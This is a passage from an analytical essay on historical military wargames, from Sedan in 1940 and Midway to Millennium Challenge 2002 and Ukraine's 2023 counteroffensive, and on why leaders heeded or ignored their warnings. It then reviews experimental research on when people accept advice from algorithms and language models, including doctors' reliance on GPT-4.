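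A second game, at Mayen on 14 February, went badly. Guderian wanted the tanks to cross the river as soon as they reached it, while more cautious officers wanted them to wait for the infantry. Gerd von Rundstedt, the army group commander, sided with the cautious officers. Halder noted that Guderian and another corps commander plainly lacked confidence in success, and wrote that the whole tank operation was "planned wrong".

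Halder responded to this by making the attack at Sedan much stronger, though he could have concluded that the army should abandon it. Even Manstein's proposals in December had left eight of the ten tank divisions with the northern army group. When the offensive began in May, seven of the ten were in the centre.

There were other reasons for the change. On 10 January an aircraft carrying part of the old plan had come down in Belgium, and the Germans had to assume that the Allies had read it. Hitler had been interested in Sedan since at least November, and on 13 February General Alfred Jodl told him that an attack there could achieve surprise. Four days later, after a breakfast that Hitler's adjutant had arranged behind the army leadership's back, Manstein explained his ideas to Hitler, who agreed with all of them. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* cites the German historian Günter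 Roth, who holds that the plan was adopted because Hitler intervened.

Melvin gives the games more credit. He thinks the Koblenz game changed Halder's mind, and that Halder was already working out how to give Army Group A more tanks by the time of the breakfast. Halder is an unreliable source on this, since he later denied that the plan had come from Manstein, but he wrote his diary entries on the days of the games.

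Since Hitler was already drawn to Sedan, the army would probably have attacked there even without the games. The games better explain why it attacked with so many tanks. Manstein had been asking for reinforcements for months, and in the games Halder saw for himself how little a single corps could do.

The Germans crossed the Meuse on 13 May, the fourth day, without waiting for the infantry. Guderian was short of time, so he reissued the orders he had written for a rehearsal game, changing only the date and hour. His superior had changed the arrangements for air support the day before, but the new instructions reached the air squadrons too late, so the bombers also flew the attack they had rehearsed. The British, by comparison, had prepared very little. Bernard Montgomery, who commanded a division in France, complained that their headquarters had not held a single exercise before the fighting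 started.

The games prepared the Germans better for the crossing than for what followed. Guderian then broke out towards the Channel against Halder's instructions, and in Roth's view this breakout gave the offensive a speed that no one had calculated in advance.

### Sixty hours to Tallinn or Riga

After Russia seized Crimea, David Shlapak and Michael Johnson of RAND ran a series of wargames in 2014 and 2015 on a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. They published the results in 2016 as *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*. Players moved battalions across a map, and rules determined the outcome of combat. NATO had about a week's warning. Various groups of officers and civilian experts tried to find a defence that worked, but the Russians always reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 60 hours.

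Shlapak and Johnson recommended a force of about seven brigades, three of them with heavy armour, ready to fight from the first day. They thought this would be enough to prevent a quick defeat, at a cost of roughly $2.7 billion a year.

Different people played the games, so one team's blunder is unlikely to explain the result. But every game started with similar forces, the same combat rules and a Russian decision to invade. More games with the same scenario would not have answered Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian armed forces, who objected in 2016 that a quick grab for the Baltic capitals was an implausible way for Russia to start a war with NATO.

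In July 2016 NATO agreed to station a battalion-sized group of about 1,000 soldiers in each of the three Baltic states and in Poland. Officials and journalists often quoted the games' figure of 60 hours, but governments had been strengthening the region's defenses since Russia seized Crimea, and four battalions were far fewer than seven brigades. The games probably made the problem harder to ignore without persuading NATO to adopt the proposed solution.

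In 2022 Russian troops reached the edge of Kyiv within days but never captured it. The games measured how long Russian troops took to reach the outskirts of a capital, and an army that gets that far may still fail to take the city. Ukraine had a much larger army than the Baltic states, so the failure at Kyiv does not refute the games.

### The Marines' tanks

In March 2020 General David Berger, the head of the US Marine Corps, published *Force Design 2030*, a plan to prepare for a war with China. He gave up all the Corps' tanks, cut its cannon artillery from 21 batteries to five, and planned to increase its rocket batteries from seven to 21. Small units would hide on islands within range of Chinese missiles and fire at Chinese ships. Berger called tanks "operationally unsuitable for our highest-priority challenges in the future" and said the Army could supply them if necessary.

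Berger cited a series of wargames, from which he concluded that heavy losses were inevitable, that hiding from the enemy's sensors was vital, and that forces able to keep fighting within range of enemy missiles were more useful than forces that had to pull back. These conclusions support the missile units. The argument against the tanks depends more on which war the Marines expect to fight than on the wargames, since it was already clear that tanks are little use against ships.

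More than 20 retired four-star Marine generals signed a private letter of concern in 2022, and several then objected publicly. They argued that the Marines had to be ready to fight anywhere, and that Berger was giving up weapons years before their replacements would arrive. They also doubted that allied governments would let the missile units onto their islands, or that supplies would reach the units there. Some critics suspected that Berger had chosen the new force first and then used the games to justify it. Outsiders could not check this, because most of the results were secret. Berger himself had written in 2020 that the early work had given too little attention to logistics.

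A game with published results gives the critics some support. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham wargamed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). The invasion usually failed, but the Marines' missile units contributed little. They could not get into Taiwan once the fighting had started, and from most other islands their missiles could not reach the Chinese fleet. Submarines and bombers did far more damage, so the results also give little support for bringing back tanks.

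Berger's successor, Eric Smith, has kept the policy and reaffirmed it in an October 2025 update. Earlier that year, Marines took their anti-ship missile launchers to the Batanes, the Philippine islands closest to Taiwan, so at least one ally was willing to host them for an exercise. As of 2026, the Marine Corps still has no tanks, and no war with China has tested Berger's forecast or his critics'.

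### Why players believe the result

Losing a game is more persuasive than reading about a plan's weaknesses. A player chooses a move in front of colleagues, expects it to work, and then watches an opponent defeat it, so he cannot easily blame the mistake on an analyst. Watching a game can have some of the same effect. Noble changed his mind after one demonstration, and Halder, who had resisted Manstein's arguments for three months, began to change his after one game.

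Persuasion is a legitimate use of a wargame. *Plans Pedagogy and Paper Wars*, a study of three games that the British, German and Russian armies played to prepare for a European war, argues that games can communicate information as well as generate it, and that they do not automatically produce good plans. An officer can use a game to promote a bad plan as easily as a good one, by writing a favourable opening situation, playing the enemy himself or ruling in his own favour when a result is close. He may do this without intending to deceive, as Roberts probably did when he played the U-boat.

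Players also improve with practice, which makes it harder to judge the advice afterwards. If thousands of officers learn the same manoeuvre and the same code word, their ships will work together better at sea, even if another manoeuvre would have been more effective. Losses may then fall because of the training, but people will credit the tactic.

A commander impressed by a wargame can ask for another in which someone who wants the plan to fail plays the enemy and the umpire reverses the ruling that mattered most. If the plan still works, he can test the remaining doubts outside the game, for instance by sending escorts to hunt one of his own submarines. These tests don't help if he won't accept a ruling against him, and some commanders have overruled the umpire.

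## Wargames whose warnings were set aside

A leader can also accept every ruling in a wargame and then ignore what the players learned. Critics usually call this a failure to listen, which is fair if the findings were new to the leader, but some leaders already knew them and had other reasons for going ahead.

### Japan's simulated cabinet

Japan founded the Total War Research Institute in the autumn of 1940, under the prime minister, to teach promising young officials how a whole country fights a war. In *Initiation of Research on Gaming Simulation in Japan*, Ichikawa (2007) reconstructs the game that the institute's first class played in August 1941. Most of the roughly 35 players were civil servants, but eight came from private firms and six from the armed forces. They formed the cabinet of "Blue Country", which represented Japan, and most took posts close to their real jobs. The simulated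 prime minister came from a private firm, so that he would not bring a ministry's habits with him.

They played seven rounds over 19 days, covering the period from August 1941 to October 1942. At the start of each round, the directors described the latest events. The ministers debated them and handed in written decisions. A panel of 34 specialists, including 14 on the economy and eight on military matters, then worked out the effects. Three officers on the staff ran the game and probably also played the Supreme Command, the army and navy staffs that answered to the Emperor rather than the cabinet.

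*Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1* preserves the players' minutes. In the game, Germany went to war with the United States in October 1941, and Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies on 15 November. In December the simulated war minister wanted to attack the Americans at once. A divided cabinet sided with its prime minister, who urged caution, but the Supreme Command insisted on war at a joint conference and prevailed. An air raid in January burned down 32,000 houses in Tokyo. Japan won a great naval battle, yet American air and submarine attacks kept getting worse. By July ministers were objecting that the country could not produce what the Supreme Command demanded for a further war, against the Soviet Union.

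The players seem not to have chosen this war freely. Prosecutors read the directors' programme to the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946), which tried Japan's wartime leaders. The programme already listed operations against the Philippines for December and an air raid on Tokyo for the new year. The game is therefore poor evidence of what a cabinet would have decided on its own, but the players did have to work out, month by month, how Japan would find the ships, rice and labour for a long war.

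The simulated cabinet's summary stops in October 1942, with Japan still fighting, and contains no forecast of defeat. According to Ichikawa, the players and directors gave that forecast when they debriefed the real prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and his ministers on 27 and 28 August. They reported that Japan could lose a war with the United States within a few years because its economy was too weak. Retellings tend to state this more firmly. *Momentum to War* (2026), a post on the blog Friar Musings, for example, says the institute concluded that Japan would lose any such war.

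In the most quoted part of the story, Hideki Tojo, then army minister, reportedly praised the players' work but called it a desk exercise. He said that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, and that unforeseen events decide wars. He then told the players not to discuss their findings. This version comes from Naoki Inose's 1983 book *The Defeat in the Summer of Showa 16* (Showa 16 is 1941 in the Japanese calendar), the basis of a 2025 television drama described in MANTANWEB's *Ryuhei Matsuda plays Emperor Showa in NHK drama*. Inose drew on interviews with surviving players, so the wording depends on memories about 40 years old. Ichikawa also writes that the army minister banned the players from revealing the report, but gives no source.

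If Tojo did say this, he was right that Japan had beaten Russia against the odds. But Russia made peace in 1905 while facing a revolution at home, and Japan was by then running out of money and men. To repeat that success, Japan needed the United States to give up early, and nothing in the players' figures suggested that it would.

### What Japan's ministers already knew

The institute had no formal role in advising the government. Colonel Kazuo Horiba, who had helped run the game, told the tribunal that the institute's teaching and actual policy were "completely separated". He had reason to understate its role, because the prosecutors were using the game as evidence that Japan had prepared for war. But *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers wrote for the US Army, also describes the institute as a research body that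 did not advise the government.

Ministers could learn about Japan's economic weakness from sources other than the institute. Makino's paper on the economic research of the army's Akimaru agency describes how the army recruited economists to compare the war economies of Japan, its allies and its likely enemies. Army officers had begun setting up the agency in 1939. Friar Musings says, without citing a source, that the War Ministry and army intelligence reached estimates similar to the institute's.

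The leaders' own statements are better evidence. Wada writes in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that the leaders fully understood that Japan could not defeat the United States in a direct confrontation. The United States produced ten times as much steel as Japan. Japan could supply only 7 per cent of its own iron ore and oil, and its oil stocks would last about two years. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said it was impossible to plan the war beyond the third year.

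Some officials used the same shortages to argue for war. On 29 July 1941, a month before the institute's debriefing, Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board that managed Japan's supplies, warned that the country would find itself "completely without resources" if nothing changed. He urged the government to make a final decision without hesitation, and wanted Japan to seize the resources of South-East Asia while it still could.

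Japan would then have to ship the oil home. According to Inose, the players expected it to lose about 1.2 million tons of merchant shipping a year and build 600,000. In November Suzuki told a conference held before the Emperor to expect annual losses of 800,000 to 1 million tons, with about 600,000 tons of new ships. The fleet would shrink every year on his figures too, yet he presented the position as manageable. Both forecasts were reasonable for 1942, when Japan lost about 1 million tons, but much too low for 1943, when it lost nearly 2 million, and 1944, when it lost almost 4 million.

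The government's plan for ending the war, adopted on 15 November, depended largely on other countries. Japan would hold what it captured and help Germany and Italy defeat Britain, and the United States would then lose the will to fight on. Wada writes that the leaders had not coordinated this with Germany or Italy in advance.

Any one minister could have blocked the cabinet's decision for war, but a cabinet that could not agree had to resign, as Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*. Tojo used this power in October 1941, when he refused to withdraw troops from China as part of a settlement with the Americans. Konoe's government fell and Tojo became prime minister. At the start of November, his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, and his finance minister held out against war for a day and then gave way. Togo had considered resigning, but a former prime minister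 warned him that his successor would support the war.

Japan's leaders therefore had the information and chose war anyway. The game could have changed the outcome only if it had led a minister to bring down the government, and even then the army would have had a say in forming the next one.

### The carriers at Midway

In early May 1942 officers of Japan's Combined Fleet met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse an attack on Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific. Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, presided. In the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, threw dice and gave the bombers nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*, and later let the *Kaga* take part in the game's next operation. A month later, in the actual battle, American aircraft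 sank both ships and two more carriers.

This account comes from *Midway* (1955), which Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, another naval officer. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida was unreliable on important points, such as his claim that the carriers were within five minutes of launching an attack when American bombs hit them. That is a reason for caution about the book, although Okumiya said he threw the dice in this account himself.

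Ugaki's ruling was also more reasonable than it sounds. Peter Perla, who has written on the history of wargaming, pointed out that land-based bombers rarely hit moving ships. In the real battle, aircraft from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly and never hit them, so even the three hits Ugaki allowed were too many. Aircraft from American carriers sank the ships.

The nine hits came from a single throw of the dice, so they were a weak forecast. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes Japanese games of the period as deterministic and says officers used what they learned in them as evidence. An admiral who cancelled the operation because of Okumiya's throw would also have made the mistake of treating a game result as evidence.

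Ugaki gave a much better warning during the games when he asked what the carriers would do if an American fleet appeared on their flank while their aircraft were away bombing Midway. The carrier staff answered vaguely. Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, told them to keep half their aircraft armed to attack ships. On the morning of the battle they did so, until their commander, Chuichi Nagumo, ordered the reserve to rearm for a second attack on the island. Soon afterwards a scout plane reported American ships.

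The fleet therefore heard the warning and took a sensible precaution, but Nagumo abandoned it when he thought no ships were near. He did not know that American codebreakers had discovered the plan and that three carriers were waiting for him. Wada notes that the games also came more than two weeks after the navy asked the Emperor to approve the Midway operation on 16 April. The officers were therefore rehearsing an operation the navy had already decided on, and stopping it would have been hard.

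### SIGMA II-64

In September 1964 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA II-64 to explore what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. Mid-level officials planned each side's moves, and senior officials reviewed them. Few wargames have had players with so much influence over the real decision. The senior players included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

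In the game, American aircraft bombed the listed targets in North Vietnam, but Hanoi kept supplying the war in the South and sent more soldiers. The Americans then had to choose between giving up and sending large ground forces. The North had little industry to destroy, and the guerrillas in the South needed few supplies from outside.

LeMay reportedly complained that the umpires had biased the game against air power. His complaint had some basis. No rule or table can determine how much bombing a government will endure, so the control team had to decide how Hanoi would react. If its members already doubted that bombing would work, the result would reflect that doubt. LeMay also wanted a much heavier and faster campaign than the gradual one most civilians had in mind, so a failure of gradual bombing would not have proved him wrong.

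The players' conclusion had support beyond the umpires. In November an intelligence panel advising the government also noted that North Vietnam's economy was overwhelmingly agricultural and cautioned against expecting too much from bombing.

Johnson approved sustained bombing in February 1965. Bundy had recommended it, putting the chance of success somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. He added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", because it would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could. Bundy had sat through the game and did not claim that its players were wrong, but he used a different measure of effectiveness, in which a failed campaign could still protect America's reputation.

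The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, lasted until late 1968. Supplies and soldiers kept moving south, and American troops in Vietnam rose from about 23,000 to more than 500,000. This closely matched what had happened in the game. The game was played more than two years before Enthoven's staff calculated that North Vietnam could replace its losses. Defenders of air power point to 1972, when much heavier bombing helped to stop a North Vietnamese offensive. That is weak evidence about whether LeMay's plan would have worked in 1965, because by 1972 the North was attacking with tanks and artillery that needed a great deal of fuel and ammunition.

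### Desert Crossing

Anthony Zinni, the Marine general who commanded American forces in the Middle East, wanted to know what would happen if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq. In late June 1999 his headquarters, Central Command, gathered about 70 people from the armed forces, the State Department, the White House and the intelligence agencies for a three-day game called Desert Crossing. It was closer to a structured seminar than to the games at Liverpool or on the *Yamato*. Groups discussed a scenario, recommended what the government should do and then responded to a new development.

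The participants concluded that removing Saddam would not by itself make Iraq stable. Rival groups might fight for power along ethnic and religious lines, neighbours such as Iran might intervene, and Iraqi exiles might have little support inside the country. The participants wanted civilian agencies to plan for reconstruction before any intervention and worried about how American troops would leave. At the time, Central Command's plan for a war in Iraq called for about 400,000 troops.

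Zinni tried to interest the civilian agencies in a joint plan but made little progress, and he retired in 2000. Before the invasion of March 2003 he called Central Command and suggested that the staff revisit Desert Crossing. By his account, nobody there had heard of it. Zinni was by then a public critic of the war, but no sign of the study has turned up in the 2003 planning either. The government released the report on the game in 2004, after the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, requested it.

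The people planning the invasion had the warning from other sources, though they seem not to have had this version of it. In January 2003 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq's groups might fight each other violently unless an occupying force prevented it. In February two scholars at the Army War College published a long list of the tasks an occupation would face. That same month General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that an occupation could need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called that estimate "wildly off the mark".

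The United States invaded Iraq with about 145,000 troops. Looting began as soon as Baghdad fell, an insurgency followed within months, and by 2006 the country was in a sectarian civil war. Participants in Desert Crossing had described most of this in general terms. They had not tested whether a larger force would have prevented it, and they could not have foreseen decisions such as the disbanding of the Iraqi army in May 2003, which many officers blame for much of the violence.

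If Central Command had kept using the report, its planners would have had a list of things to prepare. The report would have been less likely to change the minds of Wolfowitz and his colleagues, who had already rejected the Army's estimate.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was the largest military experiment the United States had held. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some commanding simulated forces and others taking part in live exercises across the country. Joint Forces Command, which developed new methods for the armed forces, ran it in July and August 2002 to test several ideas for winning wars quickly with better information and closely coordinated attacks.

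Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side, a country in the Persian Gulf. When the Blue side issued an ultimatum, he expected an attack, so he struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger and used light signals to launch aircraft, which left the Blue side no radio messages to intercept. He then fired a large salvo of missiles and sent in small boats, some packed with explosives. The simulation ruled that he had sunk 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier, which in a real war would have killed thousands of sailors and marines.

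The organisers restored the fleet and continued. General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, defended the decision by asking whether it was more useful to leave the Blue side dead for 13 days or to revive it and get 13 more days of experiment. Real paratroopers and marines were due to carry out landings on fixed dates, and the organisers could not keep them waiting while the staffs replayed the opening. Defenders of the exercise have also argued that the simulation placed the ships unrealistically close to shore and handled their defences badly. Those flaws would be a good reason to doubt the number of ships sunk, but also a reason to fix the model and repeat the attack.

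Restoring the fleet was defensible because the experiment had other parts, and the organisers could record the defeat and still learn something from the landings. Their later interventions are much harder to defend. According to Van Riper, the organisers told him to switch on air-defence radars so that the Blue side could destroy them, and forbade him to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops. When he found that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his own, he stepped down as Red commander.

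The official report supports his main complaint. It states that the organisers eventually constrained the Red side "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Before the exercise, General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, had told reporters that Red would be free to win. Afterwards his command recommended several of the tested ideas to the rest of the armed forces. Although the exercise could show whether staffs were able to use the new methods, a scripted victory was no evidence that the methods would defeat an enemy who was trying to win.

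The command had watched the attack and later described it in its own report, so it had the information. In 2008 one of Kernan's successors, James Mattis, told his staff to stop using one of the exercise's main ideas, which relied on predicting how an enemy's whole system would react to an attack. He cited other evidence, including Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

No real battle has matched the scenario closely enough to test Van Riper's result. The nearest evidence comes from the Black Sea, where Ukraine, with almost no fleet of its own, has sunk several Russian warships since 2022 with missiles and explosive boats. In the Red Sea, though, American destroyers shot down large numbers of missiles and drones in 2023 and 2024 without losing a ship. Van Riper's attack was plausible, but nobody can infer from it how many ships a real attack would sink.

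### Ukraine's counteroffensive

In early 2023 American, British and Ukrainian officers planned an offensive to drive Russian forces out of southern Ukraine. They played eight major tabletop games to develop the plan, the Washington Post reported that December. The Americans concluded that Ukraine should concentrate its forces on a single thrust south, towards Melitopol and the Sea of Azov, to cut the Russian front in two. At best, Ukrainian troops would reach the sea in 60 to 90 days. The planners expected casualties as high as 30 or 40 per cent. The Americans also wanted the attack to begin in mid-April, before the Russians could strengthen their defences further.

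Ukraine attacked in early June in three places, two in the south and one in the east, around Bakhmut, which Russia had just captured. Ukrainian commanders argued that a wide attack would stretch the Russian forces and that Ukraine could not leave the east exposed. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Bakhmut operation took brigades and ammunition that the Americans had wanted for the south.

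The main thrust ran into deep minefields. Russian drones spotted the armoured columns, and artillery and helicopters fired on them as they slowed. Within days Ukrainian commanders had largely given up massed armoured attacks and were sending small groups forward on foot. By November their troops had advanced less than 15 miles towards the sea, which was about 60 miles away.

The Americans argue that Ukraine attacked too late and in too many places. Ukrainian officers reply that the Americans had recommended a kind of attack that the American army would never attempt without control of the air. Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that by NATO's textbooks his troops should have been able to reach Crimea in four months. He first suspected that his commanders were at fault, then his soldiers, and finally concluded that the technology on both sides had produced a stalemate.

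*Plans Pedagogy and Paper Wars* describes how this argument spread to wargaming itself. Ukrainian officials dismissed the games, saying "it doesn't work like that now", and some wargamers replied that Ukraine had not carried out the plan the games produced. The reply is correct, so the offensive did not directly test the plan, but it did partly test its assumptions. The southern thrust stalled in the first minefields, and more brigades behind it would not have helped much if only a few vehicles at a time could use a cleared lane. The extra brigades would also have given Russian drones more targets while they waited.

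In August 2024 Ukraine concentrated several brigades against a weakly defended part of the border and, without controlling the air, took several hundred square miles of Russia's Kursk region in about two weeks. Concentration could therefore still work where the attackers surprised their enemy and met few mines, but in the south in 2023 the Russians had spent months preparing for the attack. The advice to attack earlier was probably better than the advice to concentrate, although by April many of the Western vehicles had not arrived and the new brigades were still training.

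Ukraine's leaders had all the information from the games, because their officers had taken part in them. They rejected the advice for reasons that looked stronger after the first week of fighting than they had in the spring. The failure of their own plan does not show that the American plan would have succeeded.

### Warnings that proved false

People remember these games because something went wrong afterwards. In September 1941, eight months before Ugaki changed the score in the Midway game, Japan's navy secretly gamed its attack on Pearl Harbor at the Naval Staff College. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* describes Yamamoto as chief referee and a specially chosen group studying the Hawaiian attack. In the first play, according to participants' later accounts, the Americans found the fleet in time and the umpires ruled two Japanese carriers sunk.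 Yamamoto went ahead with the attack, and in December he lost 29 aircraft and no carriers, so hardly anyone lists this game among the warnings that commanders ignored. The warning may still have been useful, because the planners changed the route and timing after the first play.

A wrong forecast can also be remembered as a right one. In a British game of 1905, officers studied how to send an army to Belgium after a German invasion. *Plans Pedagogy and Paper Wars* explains that the organisers had assumed, before play began, that Germany would enter Belgium only after several months of war, and with a fairly small force. Officers came away believing this, and the belief took years to dispel. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium at once, with far more troops. Yet a British government handbook on wargaming credits the game with anticipating the German plan.

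An invented example shows how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose an army games 100 plans, 20 of which have a fatal flaw. The games expose the flaw in 16 of these, but also raise false alarms about 24 of the 80 sound plans. A commander who ignored all 40 warnings would be right 24 times. Historians would study the 16 disasters, find a warning before each one and conclude that he should have listened, but few would write about the 24 false alarms.

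Nobody knows how often wargame warnings proved right. Most games are secret, and staffs have little reason to keep records of warnings that came to nothing. If a commander heeds a warning and cancels the plan, nobody can check the warning, because no battle follows. A count would require a complete set of one headquarters' games, with each forecast written down before anyone knew the outcome, and no armed force has published such a set.

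## Experiments on when people accept advice from algorithms

Charles Portal may have opposed the Admiralty's request for bombers because he distrusted calculations or because he believed in bombing Germany, and no document can show which reason mattered more. Psychologists can separate such reasons by giving hundreds of people advice that is identical except for one thing, such as who it comes from.

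### Weight on advice

In most of these experiments, a participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a second estimate. Weight on advice is how far the participant moves, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose an officer guesses that a port can unload 400 lorries a day, an adviser says 600, and the officer settles on 460:

(460 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 0.3

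A weight of zero means that the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that he adopted it completely.

When the adviser is a randomly chosen person who knows about as much as the participant, it is usually best to average the two estimates, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0.35 on a computer's advice is therefore no sign that people distrust computers, because they give other people's advice a similar weight.

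The measure cannot show whether someone judged the advice well. An officer who finds a mistake in the advice and rejects it scores zero, the same as an officer who never reads it.

### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class. Each participant chose whether a bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a model that used the same information. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answers, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither.

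People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it over their own judgment than people who had not, although its forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average and theirs by about 27. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered their confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. People who had seen the model's forecasts were also less likely to choose it when their own errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own.

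High expectations may be part of the reason. In another of the studies, participants forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. An adviser who promises too much is likely to disappoint even with good advice, as Coastal Command's scientists did with the shallow depth charge.

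People are more likely to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers gave some participants this option. About 70 per cent of them chose to use the model, even when they could change a forecast by only two percentiles, compared with just under half of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

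Logg and colleagues found what looked like the opposite. Participants who were told that advice came from an algorithm relied on it more than participants who were told that the same advice came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' estimates.

| Task | Participants | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
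| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in decision-making, to predict the result of the third experiment. On average, they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

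The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned whether the advice was right. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent, so the aversion came mostly from watching the model make mistakes.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who received no feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the model, but only 66 per cent did when it was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, so some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion.

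A commander usually compares advice with his own judgment, and over a long campaign he sees some of the advice fail. This makes his position closer to that of participants in the experiments that produced aversion to algorithms.

Even people who prefer an algorithm may give its advice too little weight. In an experiment with another 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from an algorithm that had combined 314 people's estimates, and told the rest that it came from one person. Those told about the algorithm should have adopted its estimate almost completely, but they gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the advice attributed to one person.

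### Experts who overrule a better system

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on national security, mostly for the American government. Both groups estimated a man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's.

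Three forecasts are too few to rank forecasters, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12 per cent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The study is stronger evidence that the professionals resisted advice than that they forecast badly.

Routinely overruling a more accurate adviser leads to more mistakes. Suppose a system answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, and the system will be right on 19 of those. An expert who always overrules the system therefore gains four correct answers and loses 19. To do better, the expert needs some way to recognise the four cases where the system is wrong, such as knowing a fact that the system did not have.

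Some experts can tell when to overrule an algorithm, but most seem unable to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The others did better, so a ban on overruling would have lost some useful knowledge.

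### Advice from language models

Trials with doctors provide some of the best evidence on how experts use language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own.

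In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of the model alone. Doctors with access also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may mean they engaged with the advice more carefully. Both trials used a model that is now far out of date, so they are better evidence about doctors than about what AI can do.

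Doctors can also follow bad advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received sound advice on six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73 per cent. The trial was small, but it suggests that a short course may not teach professionals to catch bad advice.

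Advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested a simulated system with emergency medical staff. Although a quarter of the system's recommendations were deliberately wrong, staff made correct decisions more often with its information and recommendations than without help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

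### Whether explanations help

Explaining advice often makes people more likely to accept it, whether it is good or bad. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model added an explanation, people relied more on its answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

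Explanations can help more if they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. Explanations helped little when checking remained hard.

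Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, as summarised in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), similarly found that the most effective designs made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

The perimeter argument for large convoys was a useful explanation because an admiral could check it on paper. A fluent paragraph on why large convoys are safer might have persuaded him just as well but given him nothing to check.

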